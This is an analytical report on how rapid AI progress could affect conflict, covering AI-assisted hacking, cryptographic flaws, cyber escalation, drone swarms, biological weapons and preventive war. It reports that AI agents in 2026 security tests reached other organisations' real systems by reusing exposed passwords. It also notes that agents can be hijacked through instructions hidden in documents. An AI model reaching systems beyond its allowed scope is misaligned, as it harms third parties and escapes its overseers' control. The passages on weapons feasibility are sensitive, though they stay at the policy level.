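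More people can also exploit those weaknesses. RAND researchers found that most novices in 2025 could not solve hard hacking puzzles, even with eight hours and help from AI chatbots. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no cyber expertise can now solve all of these puzzles in under an hour with an AI coding agent. The researchers think it reasonable to assume that novices can break into many unrepaired systems, or will be able to very soon.

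There is some evidence that this has begun. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None of the weaknesses those attackers exploited were new. In early November, however, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws companies were discovering. Attackers may be using AI partly for attacks they would have made anyway, and victims may take months to notice an intrusion.

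KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours. If an organisation can't update an old machine, disconnecting it may be more realistic.

### Weaknesses that AI systems add

Organisations could let AI install security patches and respond to attacks, but an AI agent that can change every computer in a company is also a valuable target. An attacker might steal the agent's password or hide instructions in a document it reads. The agent could also do damage without an attacker. Chismon suggests judging each automated action partly by how far its effects reach and whether someone can reverse it. By that standard, a power company could safely let an agent summarise reports now, but should wait before letting it reconfigure the company's network.

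AI agents have already gone further than their developers intended. During security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems belonging to other organisations. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents show that even careful developers can lose track of what an agent is doing. An agent that a military used against an enemy could also get into systems it was not meant to attack, such as a nearby hospital's network.

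AI also lets companies write much more software. If AI halves the number of flaws in each thousand lines of code but companies write four times as many lines, the total number of flaws doubles.

### Software with fewer flaws

In their RAND report on future warfare, Burdette and colleagues argue that software written by AI could eventually have far fewer flaws than software written by people. AI can check every line for known kinds of mistakes before the software is released. It could also rewrite old programs in languages that prevent some of these mistakes, or prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, a task that is usually too laborious for human programmers.

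A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Defenders find and repair 90% of them, and an attacker who searches independently finds 10%. Each flaw has a 1% chance of being one that the attacker found and the defenders missed, so the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If the program had only ten flaws to begin with, the chance would be about 10%. An attacker who needed three separate programs to fail would have a chance of about one in a thousand.

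Automated searching for flaws may help attackers first and defenders later, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion. Curl's experience offers some support for this. After years of checking by people and several AI tools, a much stronger AI model found almost nothing new. Curl is only one program, and a later model might find more, but heavily checked software does seem to have few flaws left that current AI can find.

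The transition could still take a long time because old equipment stays in use. If a water company replaces its control equipment at a steady rate over 20 years, half the old equipment will still be running ten years after a safer version comes out. During a technology explosion, attackers' tools could advance by decades in that time. Better software also doesn't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing impostor.

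On the evidence so far, attackers will probably gain for some years against organisations that are slow to install security updates. Large technology companies may become safer during the same period. Defenders have better prospects in the long run, but only if they replace old systems.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Reducing programming mistakes would not protect a program if the mathematics it relies on had a weakness. Much of the cryptography that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them rests on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two enormous prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. If someone found a shortcut for a problem like this, programs that rely on it would become insecure, even if they were perfectly written.

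AI has started to find such shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The next discoveries were more serious. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and have restricted access to the findings, which they say are not an immediate threat to the public.

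US agencies had already issued two seemingly conflicting warnings on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. A notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be true if the attacks are expensive, because a government might spend millions of dollars to read a rival's military messages, but nobody would spend that much to read a stranger's email.

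The remedy is to replace the affected methods, which takes much longer than repairing a program because both ends of every connection have to change. Governments and companies were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Its official American standards use different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses don't affect these standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. Even then, a spy agency could decrypt old messages it had already recorded.

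One could argue that AI developers should pause this research, because an attack nobody has worked out cannot leak. Anthropic and OpenAI defend continuing it, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Whether a pause would help depends mainly on how soon someone else would find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that other developers with similar models could soon do so too. If so, a pause would mostly delay defenders. A pause would make more sense if the discoveries depended on models that no rival could match for several years. The companies are continuing the research but restricting publication, which protects against leaks better than open research would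 but prevents outside cryptographers from checking the findings.

The July findings at least came at a good time. Willison (2026) quotes a comment that the world is choosing new cryptographic methods anyway, so AI can expose weak candidates before anyone depends on them, as it did with HAWK. This assumes that AI will not also break the methods that are chosen.

### Civilian infrastructure and military networks

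Nearly all of this evidence comes from civilian software and simulated company networks. Military networks differ in ways that could help either side. Armed forces can disconnect important systems from the internet, employ security teams around the clock and keep their code secret. But they can't easily update the software of a submarine on patrol, and changes to an aircraft's software may need months of testing. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that testers had routinely found serious security flaws in nearly all the weapon systems they examined during development.

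Secrecy also makes military software harder to judge from outside. Thousands of people have checked curl, but only a few contractors may ever see the code that controls a radar. AI could let those contractors check the code much more thoroughly without showing it to anyone else, but an enemy that stole the code could also use AI to search it for flaws.

Armed forces depend on civilian power, telephone networks, ports and railways, so an attacker could delay troops by disabling a port's cargo system, without entering a military network. The cargo system is likely to be older and less well defended than the army's own systems. Spending on the security of port and hospital computers could therefore do more for a country's defence than spending more on a military network that is already hard to enter.

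Cyber attacks may also be where a lead of a few months matters most. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over Zero Energy, while the two later models always did. A country with the only model at the later level could have attacked many networks that its rival considered safe, without having to build any factories. But it would have had to act before the rival caught up, and an attacker can rarely be sure that a flaw it found last month will still be there when war starts.

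## Would cyber attacks replace armed conflict or lead to it?

A government that can hurt a rival with cyber attacks may have less reason to bomb it. But the victim might respond with missiles, or the attacker might use a cyber attack to prepare for an invasion.

### Two decades of cyber incidents

Maness, Valeriano and colleagues maintain a dataset of publicly known cyber operations between rival states, which they describe in Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. It lists 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, or about 20 a year. About 61% were espionage, 28% were simple disruptions and 11% did more serious damage to the target's systems. The researchers score severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass deaths. Few incidents reached 5 or 6, and none scored higher.

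Victims rarely made concessions. In an earlier version of the dataset, 4.5% of 266 incidents led to a concession. The new version has 167 more incidents, and the share is 2.8%. Both percentages equal about 12 incidents, so the added cases included almost no new concessions. A state that wants territory will therefore find cyber attacks a poor substitute for an army.

Victims of cyber attacks have rarely hit back hard either. A study by Valeriano and Jensen, quoted by Marks (2019) in *The Cybersecurity 202*, concluded that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them." In 2018, for example, the US government cut off a Russian propaganda office on the day of the US midterm elections. Marks found no evidence that this discouraged later Russian cyber attacks.

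The dataset leaves out criminals and independent hackers. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which includes them, lists 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024. Neither dataset can include operations that nobody discovered. Governments may also have avoided the attacks most likely to start a war, in which case a peaceful record is weak evidence that such attacks would not start one.

### Ukraine and Iran

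About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite internet modems in Ukraine and other European countries. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats* notes that the European Union later blamed Russia. A Ukrainian official said the attack had done little harm to military communications because the army relied mainly on landlines. In December 2023, another attack cut off Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers, for several days. Neither attack visibly changed the course of the war. The first also disrupted thousands of German wind turbines, but no NATO country responded with force.

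Cyber operations achieved more when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said US Cyber Command was among the "first movers", according to Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). He said cyber and space operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors.

*The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) describes how cyber espionage helped kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel had reportedly gained access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and its mobile phone networks. It used them to confirm that Khamenei was meeting senior officials at his compound, and a cyber operation then disrupted nearby phones so his guards could not receive a warning.

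The advantage didn't last, because the cameras had revealed daily routines, which ended once bombs fell and officials went to bunkers. About four hours into the attack, the Iranian government also shut down the internet across the country. It often does this during protests, so the hacking may not have been the main reason. Uren suggests that cyber operations may be self-limiting, since a victim who is suffering badly enough will disconnect.

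Iran's own cyber attacks had little military effect. Hackers linked to its intelligence ministry wiped data at Stryker, an American medical technology company, and disrupted medical supplies. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* argues that air strikes and the internet shutdown probably damaged Iran's ability to do more. Destructive cyber attacks also take months to prepare, so missiles were quicker to use.

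In both wars, then, cyber attacks accompanied bombs and missiles. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) had described this as the usual pattern. A better example of substitution is the US response to Iran's shooting down of an American drone in June 2019. President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* points out that the cyber attack did not escalate the crisis.

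### Why victims have held back

Most cyber attacks do too little damage to be worth a war. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) cites this as the main explanation scholars give for the weak link between cyber attacks and escalation (a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict). A company can often restore wiped computers from backups within days or weeks, whereas a bombed building takes longer to rebuild and the bombing can kill people.

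Victims may also be unsure who attacked them. In a survey experiment with 2,025 Americans, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* found less support for retaliation when it was less certain who was responsible. The effect depended on the suspect, because people gave allies the benefit of the doubt more often than they did rivals. *Responding to uncertainty* argues that support for retaliation depends more on this uncertainty and the time it takes to identify the attacker than on the type of attack.

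Keeping a cyber attack secret from the public can help limit escalation even when the victim knows who did it, because leaders face less pressure to respond and can back down without embarrassment. But secrecy also makes cyber attacks poor deterrents. Political scientist Schneider explains in Good Authority's *Are cyber-operations a U.S. retaliatory option for the Saudi oil field strikes* that a threat works best when it is visible and credible. A government that reveals how it would break into a network gives the target a chance to fix the flaw.

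### Surveys and wargames

People seem less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for an air strike with similar effects. Kreps and Schneider found this in a survey of about 1,000 Americans, which tested whether the method of attack or its effects mattered more. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider, 2018) outlines an experiment of this kind about an attack on an American power plant. The attack is cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it causes economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout, which makes nine scenarios.

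The damage an attack does still affects support for retaliation, though. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes another experiment, by Leal and Musgrave, in which support for harsh retaliation rose steadily as people judged an attack to be more severe. Leal and Musgrave found "no bright line" between attacks that people would tolerate and those they would not. *Responding to Uncertainty* also cites earlier surveys in which people supported retaliation for cyber attacks that caused casualties.

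Officials have shown even more restraint than the public, at least in exercises. In *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, Schneider analysed six crisis games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders as players. In five of the games, players launched cyber attacks only after destructive conventional attacks had begun. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyber attack, and many worried that cyber attacks could lead to nuclear war.

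None of the American teams in the six games retaliated for large cyber attacks on their own side, although the organisers told them who was responsible. Some of these attacks had effects in allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons. One player explained, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically." Schneider suggests that a hacked network may not provoke the gut reaction that an explosion does. The American teams may instead have felt strong enough to ignore the attacks, in which case weaker countries might behave differently.

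In the sixth game, the leader of the American team used cyber attacks early against civilian and military targets and followed them with a large conventional offensive. The opening of the 2026 war with Iran looked more like this game than the other five. Schneider had warned that restraint depended on how much risk a leader would accept, and the games had too few leaders to tell how many would act as this one did.

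### Which restraints would survive better AI?

AI can already take over simulated company networks unaided, so attacks will probably become cheaper and more numerous. A low risk per attack could then add up. Suppose each incident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war. The chance of getting through 433 incidents without a war would still be about 65%, so a peaceful record of that length could not rule out that risk. It would mean about one war every 50 years at 20 incidents a year, but two wars a year at 2,000 incidents. The increase in wars would be smaller if most of the extra incidents were minor or if governments got used to them.

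Of the reasons for restraint, limited damage looks the weakest. If an attack wrecked generators or shut down hospitals for weeks, backups would not be enough to repair the damage, and the surveys suggest that deaths would increase demands for retaliation. The wargames suggest that leaders might resist those demands, but players don't face real victims' families, so the surveys may better indicate the pressure leaders would feel.

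Victims of cyber attacks could find it harder to tell who attacked them, because many more groups could carry out a sophisticated attack and AI could imitate another country's methods. But AI could also help investigators compare evidence faster. Greater uncertainty would help keep the peace only if victims waited to identify the attacker before responding. In a crisis, they might instead blame the obvious rival, as the survey results on allies and rivals suggest.

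Secrecy around cyber attacks has already weakened for political reasons. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran* calls it unprecedented that President Trump claimed credit for a blackout in Caracas during the January 2026 raid on Venezuela. If attackers claim credit publicly, victims can't pretend that nothing happened. More destructive attacks would be hard to hide even if attackers stayed silent.

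Whether a cyber operation leads to war may depend as much on its timing as on the damage it does. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations can relieve pressure between states at peace but make war more likely in a crisis. A country that finds foreign hackers in its air defence network may not know whether they are spying or preparing to switch it off, since both start with the same break-in. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* warns that the victim might attack first to be safe. *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict* similarly predicts the greatest danger when a cyber operation affects a state's ability to fight. That chapter relies on hypothetical cases and urges caution about them, but if AI makes intrusions much more common, governments will discover more of them during crises.

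AI could also make cyber attacks more useful for opening a war. Israel needed years to build up its intelligence on Tehran. If AI cut that work to weeks, more countries could prepare such an attack, and they could regain lost access while the fighting continued. They would still struggle to reach a network that the victim had disconnected. An attacker that expects to lose its access soon also has a reason to strike before that happens.

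### Fear of hidden intrusions

In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Fearon suggests that cyber intrusions could instead discourage war. If commanders suspect that an enemy has secretly entered their systems, they will be less confident that any complicated operation will work. When equipment fails, they won't know whether the enemy or an ordinary fault caused it. Fearon thinks this uncertainty could be "a mild force for peace" if it affects both sides about equally.

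Small doubts about each system can add up to serious doubt about a whole operation. Suppose an invasion depends on 20 computer systems, for everything from refuelling ships to guiding missiles, and a general thinks each has a 5% chance of failing because of a hidden intrusion. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 work is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

The defenders would have similar doubts, but they don't have to start the war. An attacker usually needs many units to arrive at the right place and time, while defenders who lose contact with headquarters can often keep shooting from where they are.

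Fearon's argument depends on leaders knowing that their systems might be compromised, but Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that they won't know. A government that has overlooked an intrusion might enter a confrontation expecting to win, while its rival expects to win because of that same intrusion. Both would then have less reason to compromise.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) partly tests these ideas with a wargame. The researchers divided 580 players into 115 teams, all governing the same fictional country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear rival. They randomly told each team that only it had an exploit (a secret way to disable the other side's control of its nuclear weapons), that only the rival had one, that both did, or that neither did. In the first crisis the rival seized a disputed region, and in the second it invaded.

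| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 0% |
| Only a vulnerability | 28% | 0% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Only an exploit | 41% | 21% |

Vulnerability did encourage restraint, as Fearon would expect. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60% said in the first crisis that it had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. But teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability were more aggressive than teams with neither. They should have been calmer if hidden intrusions promote peace when both sides have them. The exploit seems to have raised their confidence more than the vulnerability lowered it.

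This evidence is limited. If the groups were about equal in size, 21% is only about six teams. The players also knew of one very powerful exploit, whereas Fearon's argument is about a general suspicion that anything might fail. The argument is still plausible when governments have that kind of suspicion, but less so when a government believes it has found a decisive weakness in its enemy.

### If only one side can secure its networks

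Fearon describes how his argument could fail. One country might use advanced AI to find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications, sensors and targeting systems. That country would regain its confidence just as the enemy lost the ability to coordinate a defence. He thinks this could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least briefly. He does not know whether it is realistic or whether the enemy would notice in advance.

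The attack on Iran shows how useful a one-sided advantage can be in the first hours of a war. It is weaker evidence about a war between the United States and China, because Iran's conventional forces were also far weaker than its attackers'. A larger country could have more separate networks, and some of its units could fight without any network.

Finding every intrusion would also be difficult. If an AI system finds 99% of hidden intrusions and the enemy has planted 200, it will miss two on average. The chance that it finds all 200 is about 13%. The AI could not prove that nothing remained, so a cautious general would still have some of the doubt that Fearon expects. A less cautious general might trust a report that no intrusions remain and attack.

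The advantage would probably be temporary if the rival soon obtained similar AI, because the rival could then remove the attacker's intrusions too. Until then, a country can protect itself partly by cheaper means, such as the backup communications and secure control systems that Fearon recommends even with current technology. Ukraine used landlines as a backup in 2022, when its satellite modems stopped working.

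## Could new weapons kill on a large scale without being nuclear?

Cyber attacks have killed few people so far, and conventional wars usually take months or years to kill large numbers. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945, and a nuclear war today could kill many millions. Faster research might produce non-nuclear weapons that kill on that scale. Besides drone swarms and biological weapons, the candidates include lasers, anti-satellite weapons and machines that build things molecule by molecule.

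### One drone for every person

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one large hangar could hold as many armed, insect-sized drones as there are people alive, so a country might build them quickly and in secret. They assume 10 billion drones and allow each one a space of 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres, about the size of a large beetle. Their example hangar measures 76 × 180 × 19 metres.

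Their footnote contains a mistake. It puts the space for each drone at 16 cubic centimetres, but 4 × 4 × 2 is 32. The correct volumes are

$$10^{10} \times 32\ \text{cm}^3 = 320{,}000\ \text{m}^3 \ \text{(drones)}, \qquad 76 \times 180 \times 19\ \text{m}^3 \approx 260{,}000\ \text{m}^3 \ \text{(hangar)}$$

The hangar would therefore hold about 8.1 billion drones packed without gaps, or roughly one for each person alive. Ten billion would need about a quarter more space. The mistake hardly matters, since a second hangar would hold the rest. Getting drones this small to fly to their targets is much harder than storing them.

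### Range and power

*Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot that can hover and follow a path using only its onboard sensors and computer. In one demonstration it flew 1.2 metres in 30 seconds, avoided plants and landed on a sunflower. A person steered it with a joystick, and it did not carry its own power supply.

By a rough calculation, the robot could fly about 160 metres on a battery. Its wings can lift about 2.4 grams, but it needs about 30% more lift than weight to steer accurately, so it can weigh at most 1.85 grams. That leaves 0.55 grams for a battery. A good lithium battery stores about 900 joules per gram, and the robot uses 2.16 watts to hover and run its electronics, so it could fly for just under four minutes. The 160 metres assumes a speed of 0.7 metres a second, which was the top speed in one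 of the tests and is slower than a light breeze. The real range would be shorter, because the battery's weight would increase the power needed. The battery would also leave no capacity for a weapon.

*Insect-Sized Microdrones* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2025) reports that a Chinese military university has shown mosquito-sized drones about two centimetres long that weigh 0.3 grams. But *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) reports that most flying robots under a gram still need a tether or can fly only briefly. Engineers would have to invent much better artificial muscles and power sources to make them into weapons. Bees fly for kilometres, so physics allows long flights at this size, and AI might find suitable materials sooner than people would.

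Larger drones avoid much of this problem. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, notes that a 30-gram drone can already fly for about half an hour. If each drone took up half a litre, eight billion would fill about 15 hangars. Making that many would be harder than storing them. Denain and Rivière think the world could make up to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030. At that rate, eight billion would take 40 years. If automated factories then doubled output every year, it would take a little over five years.

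### Reaching a city

Small drones would need something larger to carry them most of the way to their targets. Choussat thinks one large aircraft or missile could carry up to tens of thousands. With 10,000 on each carrier, an attack on everyone on Earth would need 800,000 carriers, too many for any country to hide. An attack on one city would need far fewer, though air defences might destroy some carriers before they released their drones.

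Navigation is less of an obstacle. Drones have been able to map the inside of buildings and find people since at least 2022, although the drones that do this well cost tens of thousands of dollars. Choussat argues that an attacker who did not care whom it killed could use much simpler software than an army, which has to recognise its own troops and see through camouflage. This is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it with thousands of cheap drones in a real city.

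Analysts disagree more about defences. In a study for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Kallenborn (2020) argues that defenders have many ways to stop a swarm, including shooting at the drones and attacking the communications between them. Choussat replies, in effect, that drones that make all their decisions on board have no radio link to jam. He adds that nets leave gaps and that buildings can shield drones from microwave weapons. Cities would also have to install their defences before an attack. His argument is convincing for a surprise attack on a city by larger drones, but closed windows and fly screens would protect many people from insect-sized ones.

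As a rough guide, Ukraine uses about eight drones for each Russian soldier that drones kill or irrecoverably wound. At that rate, a million drones would cause about 125,000 casualties. Civilians would be less prepared than soldiers, but attackers would lose drones in transit. A very large swarm could therefore plausibly kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb. At the same rate, killing 100 million people would take about 800 million drones, which is four years of world production at Denain and Rivière's highest figure for 2030.

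START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, the announcement of a later talk by Kallenborn, similarly compares swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons. Kallenborn also warns that a government might use swarms for genocide by having them select victims by appearance, which nuclear weapons cannot do.

He still thinks swarms would be a poor deterrent, because a deterrent has to be reliable and the other side could build defences. Choussat thinks they would suit weaker states, because a swarm stays in the city it attacks, while a disease could spread back to the attacker. A country with nuclear weapons would gain little from swarms, but one without them might settle for a threat that would probably work.

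### Lasers and attacks on satellites

Directed-energy weapons damage their targets with a beam of light or microwaves. Israel has shot down drones with lasers in combat, and several other countries have done so in tests. A powerful military laser today produces around 100 kilowatts. It would have to fire continuously for about 20 years to deliver as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

A weapon can kill with very little energy, as a bullet does. But a laser hits one target at a time, needs a clear line of sight and works badly in fog, rain and smoke. Better power supplies and cooling would let it fire more often, but it still could not reach people behind a wall or beyond the horizon. Microwave weapons can disable several drones at once. Lasers and microwave weapons therefore look more useful for protecting people from drone swarms than for killing large numbers of people.

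The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile. Russia's test in 2021 left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. AI-assisted research could make such missiles cheaper, or produce small spacecraft that disable satellites at close range. But destroying a network of thousands of satellites one by one would be slow, and the debris would endanger the attacker's own satellites.

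An attack on satellites would kill people mostly by disrupting services, such as storm warnings and navigation for ambulances. Many of these services have backups on the ground. The deaths could not plausibly match those from a nuclear war, unless the loss of satellites that detect missile launches helped start one.

### Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe its goal as a 3D printer that could assemble almost any stable structure, including medicines and computer chips. Cells contain molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions, and physicists have moved single atoms with microscopes since 1989, but nobody has built anything like a general-purpose printer.

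Cells prove that some forms of APM work. They are weaker evidence that a machine could make almost anything, because they build from a limited set of materials and mostly work in water. A single machine would also be too slow. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to assemble one gram. APM would need enormous numbers of machines working in parallel, and the obvious way to get them is to have the machines copy themselves.

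Such copying could be fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week in ideal conditions. At one doubling a week, a gram of machines would become about 1,000 tonnes in 30 weeks. Flies don't multiply like this for long in the wild because they run out of food and other animals eat them. Machines might have no predators, but they would still need energy and raw materials, and would have to copy themselves without accumulating errors.

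Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could be as deadly as nuclear weapons if it let someone mass-produce other weapons cheaply, or if self-replicating machines escaped control. But it depends more than any other candidate on inventions that may never be made. A century of progress in a decade would make those inventions more likely, but there is no good way to estimate by how much.

### Biological weapons

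A contagious disease can spread without further effort, so the number of deaths does not depend on how many weapons the attacker can build. The Black Death killed between a third and half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an engineered disease could be deadlier, and that a single release could kill most people on Earth if nobody had prepared. That death toll would exceed most estimates for a nuclear war.

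The worst case for biological weapons may not be achievable. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, James Fearon cites a 2025 review that found that experts disagree about whether anyone could design a disease that causes a pandemic. But natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, so a biological weapon could kill as many people as a nuclear war and still fall far short of the worst case.

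Fearon is "slightly less concerned" about states using biological weapons than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents. A state that attacks with a disease risks retaliation, breaks international agreements and may make its own people sick. He thinks a disease that harmed only one population would be hard to make, because people vary so much genetically and immune systems are so complex.

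Fear of retaliation does little to protect victims who cannot retaliate. The Syrian government, for example, used chemical weapons against its own civilians during the civil war. Faster medical research could weaken the fear of infection, since a government that had secretly developed a vaccine might think its own people were safe. Fearon notes that researchers have not agreed on why armies have used biological weapons so rarely.

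Small groups have fewer reasons to hold back. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s to start an apocalyptic war. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, but its attempted biological attacks failed. Despite the cult's money and trained scientists, lack of skill limited the damage more than lack of will did.

If AI supplied the skill, the risk of such an attack would depend heavily on how many people could carry one out. Suppose one person in a million would use a biological weapon if they could. Among 10,000 people with the ability, there would be about a 1% chance that anyone was willing, while among 10 million, about ten people would be. Laboratory accidents would also become more likely as more people did dangerous work, even if none of them intended harm.

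Drones could spread to small groups too, because their parts are ordinary consumer goods. But a group that wanted to kill a million people with drones would need millions of them and a way to deliver them. Police could notice that much more easily than they could notice work in a small laboratory.

### How much does AI help novices?

The best evidence from a real laboratory is an eight-week randomised trial run in 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out tasks like those involved in producing a virus. Half could use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The developers had switched off some of the models' safety filters.

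Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

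AI helps novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than with lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A person can get the right answer from a model and still fail to carry out the procedure by hand.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards as a precaution does not show that the models could have given such help.

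The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about models available at the end of 2026. In hacking, novices went from mostly failing hard puzzles in 2025 to solving them all about a year later. Biology should change more slowly as long as people have to do the laboratory work by hand. If robots did that work, novices would no longer need manual skill, and access to the robots and materials would matter more.

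### Faster defences

Fearon hopes AI would also be very good at designing vaccines and antidotes. If infections doubled every week, a vaccine that came ten weeks sooner would arrive when about a thousandth as many people were infected. But AI can shorten design much more easily than trials and manufacturing. Although Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, American regulators didn't authorise it until that December.

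Other defences work before anyone has identified the disease. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling better protective equipment, building networks to detect new diseases, and installing far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light can kill germs in indoor air. Faster research could make all of these cheaper. Lamps and masks also have an advantage over vaccines, because a well-fitted mask filters out engineered germs as effectively as natural ones.

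Governments could also restrict access to dangerous tools. Fearon thinks the United States and China might cooperate on this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to stop nuclear weapons spreading. Biology is harder to control than nuclear technology, because the same equipment and knowledge are used to make medicines, and because inspectors would struggle to spot forbidden work. Safeguards on AI models help for a limited time, because anyone can remove them from open-weight models, which have recently been only months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. If the gap in biology is similar, a country that starts building stockpiles only when a dangerous closed model appears may have less than a year before an open-weight model is as capable.

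## Would rapid shifts in power make states more likely to start wars?

A government that expects a new weapon to put a rival far ahead may prefer to fight before anyone has built it, while it still has a good chance of winning. Such preventive wars are harder to explain than they seem, because both governments know that fighting is expensive and could agree on new terms instead.

### Why a deal usually exists

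*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is a classic account of why governments sometimes fail to agree. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth $100 billion. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each country $10 billion. On average, fighting is worth $50 billion to A and $30 billion to B. Any split that gives A between $50 billion and $70 billion is therefore better for both than war.

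A stronger country can demand a larger share, but there is still a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon therefore thinks a good explanation of a war has to show what stopped the two governments from making a deal, as well as why a country wanted to attack. He treats each country as a single rational decision-maker, which leaves out leaders who benefit from wars while other people suffer the harm, although he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice.

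Private information is one obstacle to a deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians thought little of Japan's army, perhaps because Japan had kept its strength secret. Japan could have tried to correct them by explaining how it planned to win, but that would have made winning harder. Rivals also have reason to doubt such claims, because weak countries exaggerate their strength. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same planes over a parade more than once to make its air force look larger.

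The other obstacle is that nobody can force a government to keep a deal it would gain by breaking. Suppose A would win 75% of the time if it struck first but only 45% if B did. A would then need at least $65 billion to forgo a surprise attack, but B would attack if A got more than $55 billion, so no split would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that many wars start in quite this way. European leaders in July 1914 strongly believed that attacking first was an advantage, but they had been at peace with the same weapons before then.

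### When a declining state fights

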